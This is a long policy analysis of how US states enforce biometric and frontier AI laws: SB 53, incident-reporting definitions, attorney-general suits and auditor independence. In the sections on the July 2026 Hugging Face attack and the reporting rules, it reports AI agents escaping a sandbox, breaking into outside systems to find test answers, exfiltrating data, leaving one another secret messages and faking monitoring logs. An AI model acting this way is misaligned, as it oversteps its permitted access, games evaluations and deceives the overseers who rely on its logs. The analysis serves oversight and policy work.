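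Workday argued that it was not Mobley's prospective employer and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 the judge allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the screening to its software. Local Law 144 places no duties on vendors, but if courts accept Mobley's theory, vendors will face liability for discrimination under laws that are already decades old.

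In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward for other applicants over 40 whom Workday's tools had allegedly screened out since September 2020. The group could be very large, since Workday said in a filing that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

Mobley's case is much harder to prove than a BIPA claim. A missing consent form is itself a violation, but rejecting an applicant is illegal only if the reason is. Mobley has to show that the software put protected groups at a disadvantage, which requires records from Workday and its customers as well as expert analysis. He also can't count on a fixed sum per violation. Because he encountered the same vendor many times, he has much more evidence than someone rejected once by one employer would. Still, a lawsuit could get records that never appear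 in a New York bias audit.

### Texas and its single enforcer

Texas passed its own biometric law at about the same time, in 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Like BIPA, it requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing fingerprints or face scans for a commercial purpose, though it does not require a written release. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, five times the highest fixed damages under BIPA.

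For almost 13 years, no Texas attorney general sued anyone under the state's biometric privacy law. Ken Paxton brought the first case in February 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, over the same feature for naming people in photographs that had cost Facebook $650 million in Illinois a year earlier. The private plaintiffs in Illinois had spent years establishing how the feature worked and what a settlement might be worth, which probably made the Texas case easier to bring. Texas also hired private law firms to help run the case.

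Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years, more than twice the Illinois settlement. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion, though that sum also settled claims about tracking users' locations and private browsing. The money from both settlements went to the state, while most of the Illinois settlement went to users who filed claims.

The Texas law seems to have had some effect even before the first case. In 2018 Google offered an app feature that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas. A large company with careful lawyers may obey a law that nobody has enforced, especially if a violation could cost $25,000 per person. A restaurant or warehouse with a fingerprint clock had less to fear, because the attorney general was unlikely to look at it.

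The two states' laws were therefore enforced against different companies. Texas got more money from Meta in one case than Illinois users did, without threatening small employers, but it took 13 years to begin enforcing its law. Private lawyers in Illinois also started slowly, then sued thousands of companies of every size. The frontier AI laws follow Texas in leaving penalties to public officials, which avoids the excesses of *Cothron* but creates the same risk that the laws will go unused for years.

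## Attorneys general and the frontier AI laws

Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have sued anyone under its penalty provisions. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over an attack its AI agents carried out on another company, but he relied on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to all businesses.

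### What California can penalize

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against a large frontier developer. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes the developer liable if it fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, leaves required content out of a document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own frontier AI framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million.

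The required documents include a transparency report for each new frontier model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the report must state the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarize the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The penalty section does not apply to smaller frontier developers, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could skip the report without owing a penalty under SB 53. Bonta might still be able to sue it under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful" business practice.

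The maximum penalty is tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue and spending. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. If Josh You's estimate for Epoch AI is right, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Delaying a release to finish a safety measure can cost much more than the penalty for skipping it. If a new model would add $1 billion a year in sales, a week's delay would cost about $19 million in sales, though some customers would buy later. A developer that cared only about money would release the model on time, even if certain to pay the full $1 million penalty.

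SB 53 also does not specify how to count violations. BIPA had the same gap, and it took a state supreme court ruling and an amendment to settle how much a company could owe for repeated scans.

### Two complaints from the Midas Project

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for classifying dangerous abilities. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework requires special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it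 can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

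The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The second point is strong because SB 53 would have let OpenAI revise the framework at any time. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

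If OpenAI did misread its own policy, good faith might not be a defense. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for statements, but its penalty section has none for a developer that departs from its framework. An honest mistake would presumably make the violation less serious and the penalty smaller.

The September complaint is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign it a risk tier from one to three for each. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

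OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity risk. But the Midas Project pointed out that the framework does not assess loss of control.

Anyone can compare OpenAI's promise with its reports and see that the tiers are missing. But OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, in which case it may have followed its framework but published incomplete transparency reports. If it never assigned them, it broke its promise. A subpoena could quickly establish which happened. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each of the 12 missing tiers did.

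In February, Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors often decline to say whether they are investigating, which protects companies from suspicion if a complaint is baseless. But it leaves outsiders with a version of the null compliance problem, because they cannot tell whether the state cleared OpenAI, is still investigating it or never looked into the complaint.

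### After the Hugging Face attack

Officials responded much more openly to a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing experimental models when agents running on them escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. About 700 agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, according to California's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

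OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. On August 3, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to the company. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the letter. The officials thought OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked it to preserve evidence, to protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it had them under control.

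A letter like this cannot force a company to hand over documents. Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further and issued a subpoena on August 24 for all potentially relevant documents and data. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) said the investigation would examine whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws.

California announced a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena on September 30. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state was monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with California law. Bonta filed suit in San Francisco on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Enforcement by a public official is therefore not always as slow as it was in Texas, which took almost 13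 years to bring its first biometric case.

California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it tested its models under strict control while removing safeguards from them and failing to monitor the tests. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information.

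OpenAI objected that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said it had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The problem seems to be widespread, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI. But that doesn't rebut the accusation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

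According to Xinhua, OpenAI told the state during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the two counts use the same definition, the public had heard about roughly a third of them. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

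Bonta has another source of authority over OpenAI, a memorandum of understanding from 2025, when the company restructured. A coalition that included the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, asked him to evaluate whether the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation was keeping its commitments in the memorandum and whether those commitments ensured independent oversight. An agreement like this applies to a named company, so nobody has to decide whether the company meets a threshold. But it depends on the company needing the state's approval for something, which is rare. The lawsuit names the foundation as a defendant, though the complaint's title page cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws.

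### Why officials used older laws

California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company was the first major AI company to request changes to the law, which it had originally opposed.

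SB 53's ban on misleading statements would also have been awkward to use. It covers statements about catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, and about the company's compliance with its framework. A false assurance that a test environment is secure might fall outside both, since stealing five datasets causes far less than $1 billion in damage. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state challenge a deceptive business practice regardless of the size of the danger.

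The remedies in the older laws are also more useful against a company that is still running the same kind of test:

| | SB 53's penalty section | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | A missing or deficient document, a prohibited statement, an unreported incident or a departure from the framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Interference with rights that a community or many people share |
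| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation by each defendant, plus restitution and profits | None sought separately |
| Order to change conduct | Not provided | Yes | Yes |

A court order could require OpenAI to change how it tests models, while a $1 million penalty would leave that decision to the company. Similarly, in the Clearview AI litigation under BIPA, a court-enforced limit on which customers Clearview could serve achieved more than the proposed payment to the class.

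Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control and held both OpenAI defendants responsible for each, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it counted each customer OpenAI had misled, a million customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion per defendant. Surrendered profits could also amount to a large sum, but the state would have to show which profits came from the unlawful conduct.

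The other 15 states had a simpler reason to rely on consumer protection law, since none of them is among the three that have enacted frontier AI laws. General statutes let Alabama and Iowa act within weeks of an event their legislatures had never considered.

Broad laws give developers much less guidance, however. SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework, but a ban on unfair practices doesn't specify how many monitors a test environment needs, so a court may have to decide afterwards whether the company's precautions were good enough. Judges in different states could also disagree. A deception case is also weaker against a company that never promised to be careful.

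### Promising less

Once a safety promise is legally binding, a company's lawyers have a reason to make it vague. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a developer could in effect write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The developer could also drop a promise it later found inconvenient by publishing a new policy.

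According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, a company's framework under SB 53 must cover certain topics, including internal governance, the response to incidents and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An empty framework would therefore violate the law. But a company could address each topic in a few general sentences, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for any of them.

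The February complaint was possible only because OpenAI had tied specific safeguards to a specific risk level. If its framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the Midas Project would have had no definite standard to compare with the company's conduct. The September complaint likewise depended on a specific promise to assign tiers. Companies watching these disputes may conclude that making specific promises exposes them to accusations, even if it has not yet led to a penalty.

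A developer with two documents, as OpenAI has, could also reduce the risk by keeping its detailed commitments in an internal policy that it describes as voluntary and putting only general ones in the document it publishes for regulators. OpenAI does not seem to have done this, since its Frontier Governance Framework included loss of control and its Preparedness Framework did not. Even so, a dispute over which document binds a company could take up much of an enforcer's time.

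The maximum penalty of $1 million gives a company little reason to weaken its policy. The Unfair Competition Law may give it a stronger one. Bonta's suit uses OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing as evidence of deception, so a company can reduce its legal risk under both laws by promising less. Customers, investors and employees may press companies to promise more, because a vague framework looks bad next to a competitor's detailed one.

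There is little evidence yet about which pressure is stronger. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes an open statement from November whose signatories accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The quoted passage does not link this to SB 53, and competition could explain such a change just as well. Researchers could study this by comparing successive versions of each company's framework, since the law requires companies to publish revisions and explain them.

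A legal minimum would limit how far a company could lower its safety standards. The ban on unreasonably risky releases in New York's 2025 bill would have done this, but the final RAISE Act does not include it. The drawback of a minimum is that officials have to decide what counts as safe enough, a decision SB 53 leaves to the companies.

### Lawyers, engineers and budgets

The complaint against OpenAI gives a rough idea of the effort California can put into a major case. Its title page lists eight state lawyers under Bonta, three of them in senior or supervisory positions. The list does not show how much of their time the case takes or how many investigators and technical experts help them. Still, eight lawyers is far more than the 0.4 of a post that Colorado budgeted for the first six months of its new AI law.

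A case like this can easily cost more than a penalty under SB 53 would bring in. If each of the eight lawyers cost the state $250,000 a year, a year of full-time work would cost $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for one violation. Attorneys general don't have to make a profit on enforcement, but they do have to choose between cases. According to Boone, at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm that its chatbots allegedly did to children and other users. Those cases have identifiable victims and need the same kind of staff as an SB 53 case would.

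Because so few companies build frontier models, a small team could read every framework and transparency report they publish. The Midas Project did roughly this, without any power to demand documents, and found both of the violations it has alleged.

Technical knowledge is harder to obtain. To resolve the February complaint, someone would have to judge whether OpenAI's substitute tests could measure long-range autonomy. A consumer protection lawyer is unlikely to know, and the people who do know mostly work for AI companies or could earn more there. The state competes with these companies for experts, including some who worked with Ziosi on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53. Michael Chen has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic, and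 Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has gone to OpenAI.

California also divides the work between two agencies. Developers send incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. But only the attorney general can sue. If a summary contradicts a company's public framework, that helps enforcement only if someone at the emergency office notices and tells the attorney general's office.

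New York's arrangement should reduce this problem, because the office that receives the reports will also enforce part of the RAISE Act. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, so staff there are used to dealing with the same companies year after year. Fees from large developers will make the office less dependent on the general budget. It is still unknown whether it can hire people who understand frontier models.

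States can fill some gaps by hiring outsiders. Texas used private law firms in its case against Meta, and California could hire independent engineers to examine OpenAI's test records. This works once a case is under way, but to notice a violation, a state needs people who follow the companies continuously.

### Trust and verification

Supporters of SB 53 think regulation should start with disclosure. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and others, argues that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. It says SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the results, and government bodies check their claims. The paper calls the law "a critical first step" and predicts that California will need stronger ways of evaluating models and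 better information about serious incidents. John Bailey's October report for the American Enterprise Institute also favors starting with disclosure.

ARI also calls SB 53 a good first step, but argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. It says enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, so the state may catch only egregious violations. It also objects that SB 53 does not require developers to reduce a catastrophic risk they discover in a model already on the market.

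Both sides want verification and disagree mainly about how much SB 53 already provides. The state receives documents under the law, and its attorney general can investigate and sue. But SB 53 gives no official a routine right to inspect a laboratory or repeat its tests, and it does not require an outside audit. Whistleblowers could make up for some of this, though *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. An engineer who notices a broken promise but has no responsibility for critical safety incidents may hesitate to report it.

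The events of 2026 partly support the case for disclosure. Without published frameworks, the Midas Project could not have identified either alleged violation, and OpenAI would not have had to explain itself. But readers could not determine from the public documents whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous, or learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. That number came out only after the state, which had the power to compel answers, began asking questions.

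California may soon give its officials more power. On November 18, the state released a report commissioned by Governor Newsom that proposed independent monitors inside AI laboratories and emergency orders to shut systems down, according to Hashim and colleagues. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said the next day that he would start working with the legislature in January to enact the report's recommendations.

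## Which AI incidents must be reported

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and their laws define those incidents in the same way. The first prominent test of that definition was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which California said fell below the reporting threshold in its law, SB 53. The public learned of the attack only because the two companies involved chose to disclose it.

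### Four kinds of incident

According to the text of SB 53 on the legal research site Counsel Stack, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
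4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless it led to an injury.

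The deadlines differ:

| State | Deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | The developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | State emergency management agency and attorney general |

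In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms that the signed Illinois law kept both deadlines.

Governor Hochul proposed giving developers in New York 15 days to report an incident, as California does, and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislative leaders negotiated a shorter deadline and a "reasonable belief" standard, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The standard may matter more than the number of days, because a developer in California that is still investigating can argue that it has not yet discovered a critical safety incident.

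Under all three laws, a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time, because the time to report doesn't start running until the developer learns something about the incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

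The report can be very short. California's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to Counsel Stack. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) lists the same four items. Members of the public can also file reports, but officials don't have to review them.

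### Applying the definition to the July attack

The attack happened while OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the event against each part of the definition. They ruled out the first three categories because those require actual harm of a kind or size that the attack did not cause. To fall into the fourth category, an incident must meet all three of its elements.

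The first element is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every means available to complete their task. Stronger evidence came in late August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log that the developer relies on for monitoring seems close to what the statute describes.

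The second element is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing something else, so Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this element. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only tests designed to produce the deceptive behavior itself. If it excluded every evaluation, it would miss some of the riskiest work developers do, because they sometimes test their strongest models with the usual safeguards turned off.

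The third element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities could make it more dangerous, and that an attack with limited costs and no injuries is far from a mass-casualty event.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The July attack involved both, though on a much smaller scale. The fourth category also requires only behavior that demonstrates a materially higher risk, not a near-catastrophe. But the statute doesn't define "materially" or specify what to compare the risk with, so a court could decide either way.

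A developer has to work through all this before it knows whether to file a report. Arnold and Llerena object that this order is backwards, because officials often need the facts in a report to judge whether a model was deceptive or dangerous. A developer that is unsure about any one element can decide that it doesn't have to report. Because reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether it filed one.

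The computing threshold creates another gap, because SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during testing. An Anthropic manager later told legislators that one of those models was not a frontier model. Even if that model had caused serious injuries, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the incident.

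### The hearing of August 10

Two California State Assembly committees had already scheduled a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity when news broke of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified on August 10, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He described the incidents as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models acting on their own to break into the live systems of uninvolved parties. He acknowledged that the information came from voluntary disclosures, not from any reporting requirement.

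Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI had not met the threshold in SB 53. He didn't say how many reports the portal had received or which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. He also testified that his office had briefed developers on their duties after the incidents and was still setting up procedures for handling reports, more than seven months after the law took effect.

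The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the committees' background paper for the hearing, describes reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves out deception, the only category that might have applied. Bauer-Kahan also left it out when she listed the law's thresholds to Snow, so Snow did not have to defend the state's view of the most doubtful point.

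Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful to the state than reports under the law would be. She is probably right about disclosures as detailed as OpenAI's, because the law requires so little in a report, but a company can choose to publish nothing.

OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, told the committees that he could not yet legally classify the attack because the company was still investigating. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged its models' role on July 21. If the attack was reportable and the reporting period started no later than that day, California's deadline passed by August 5, before Lindsay testified. New York's 72 hours would have ended by July 24. But under California's rule, OpenAI could argue that the reporting period had not started because the company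 had not established that the event was a critical safety incident.

The state's first yearly summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary may not resolve Bauer-Kahan's doubts, because if it lists no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred, developers interpreted the definition narrowly, or someone broke the law by failing to report one.

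### Was the definition too narrow?

In September, the emergency office defended the law to Mission Local, saying the state did not intend SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is sensible as a general rule, since AI companies face phishing emails and stolen passwords like any other business, and a state office for catastrophic AI risk doesn't need to hear about each one. But that is no reason for the law to exclude an attack that the company's own models carried out against an outsider without human direction.

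State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack if Newsom had not vetoed it. The bill's text mostly supports him. ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that the bill defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in any of several ways, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft of its weights, or a critical failure of the controls on it.

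The July attack fits the first and last of these well, and nobody would have had to prove deception. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so Wiener's conclusion is probably right but not certain.

New York's legislature passed nearly the same definition in 2025, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the state later replaced it with California's narrower one. Legislators in two states had therefore approved a broader reporting rule before the attack, but neither version was kept.

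In August, OpenAI requested a change to SB 53 that would have required developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). The company defined these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly but would miss other warning signs. The day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, it announced that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing website. That escape would probably not have counted, because it apparently did not threaten anyone's confidential information.

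The definition does not appear to have been amended later in 2026. OpenAI published its request on August 21, only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills. The session closed on September 30, the governor's deadline for signing them, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7, according to her office's announcement, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed it the next day, provided that its technical problems are fixed. He wrote in *RTFB* (2026) that it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been in the first place. The legislature has not yet voted on the bill.

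### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events likely to change what the government or the public understands about AI risk. These could include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, and safety or security failures. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even if they harmed nobody. Because a basic report takes little work, they think the law can cover many kinds of events and reserve narrower definitions for more demanding disclosures.

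The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, takes a similar approach. Three of its four reporting triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. The table compares how the rules would probably treat three events in which nobody is injured.

| Event | Current state laws | SB 1047 and New York's 2025 bill | OpenAI's proposal | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
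| A thief copies a model's weights | Not reportable | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A model breaks into another company's systems and steals data | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable | Reportable if it counts as loss of control |
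| A model escapes a test environment but attacks nobody | Same as above | Same as above | Probably not reportable | Reportable if it counts as loss of control |

"Loss of control" could become as contentious as "deception" is now. Lindsay told the Assembly committees that the term has technical and legal meanings that depend partly on whether the model was pursuing the goal it had been given and whether people could contain it. OpenAI's agents were trying to complete their assigned test, so the company might have argued that it had not lost control of them. SB 53 leaves changes to the reporting rules to the legislature, but Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have limited power to refine them as such disputes arise.

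A broader rule would produce more reports, but probably a manageable number. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If five developers each reported 80 events a year, the state would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. A small team could read them, though investigating the serious ones would take more people. SB 53 also allows the emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, so a federal law would not necessarily require developers to report twice.

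Finding incidents is likely to cost developers more than reporting them. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test logs to find its three cases, and outside firms helped OpenAI examine billions of agent actions. A reporting rule without a duty to monitor would therefore favor companies that don't look for incidents, because they would have less to report. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem if a company must report only what it finds in a risk assessment but can decide how thorough the assessment is. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments.

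Another proposal is to let companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that finding a problem doesn't expose a company to punishment. This might make companies more candid, but officials would find it harder to follow up on a particular incident or notice that one company kept having the same problem.

Short deadlines can also distract engineers who are still trying to contain an incident. Arnold and Llerena would let a company send a simple notice first and a full report later, and would put less urgent events in periodic reports. The three state laws already provide for large developers to send summaries, normally every three months, of risks from their internal use of models. Near misses could go in those summaries.

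Officials would also need more detail than they request on the current forms. Arnold and Llerena list questions that mattered in the Hugging Face case, such as how secure the test environment was, whether the instructions had encouraged the behavior, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen earlier warnings. A company could file a lawful report without answering any of these. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to be able to specify what reports must contain and to investigate when answers are inadequate.

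The state also has to share what it learns. Kyla Guru, the Anthropic manager who testified on August 10, said her company reviewed its test logs because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A confidential report to the emergency office might not have prompted that review. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention other developers. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn companies that may have the same weakness and, where appropriate, the public.

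## Outside auditors: who picks, pays and checks them

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers study what its agents had done. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days in total at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They studied activity from June 26 to July 13, focusing mostly on the last week. Their inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, how OpenAI had investigated the attack, or what the company planned to fix.

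OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the published findings. The researchers kept the right to describe the general terms and to say whether an important redaction had gone unexplained. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they pointed out.

SB 53 gives outside researchers no right to this kind of access, so the inquiry depended on OpenAI's consent. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved and analyze training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, and California has passed two laws about auditors, but all three laws let the company choose who examines it.

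### The client's hold on the auditor

An auditor hired by the company it audits may lose the client by reporting bad news, and other companies may avoid a firm known for strictness. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no market in which the audited company didn't hire the auditor directly. They cite a study that compared credit ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from an agency paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

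An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly when:

chance of exposure × loss if exposed > value of the business that honesty would cost

Suppose an auditor would lose a client worth $1 million in future profit if it wrote a harsh report, and would lose $5 million from other work if it were caught lying. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of being caught is above 20 percent.

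Each of the usual remedies changes one part of this calculation. Licensing gives the auditor more to lose, because the state can take the license away. Independence rules forbid shareholdings, job offers and fees that depend on the result, but the auditor still hopes for next year's contract. If a regulator assigns auditors at random, pleasing the client no longer helps win that contract. Paying auditors from a central fund stops the client from withholding the fee. Re-checking a sample of the auditor's work raises the chance of exposure.

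The remedies also depend on one another. The threat of losing a license is weak if nobody checks the auditor's work. Checking the work is less effective if clients can still reward a lenient auditor with more business. Even an auditor assigned at random could take a bribe, or skip the measurements if the fee is too low to pay for them.

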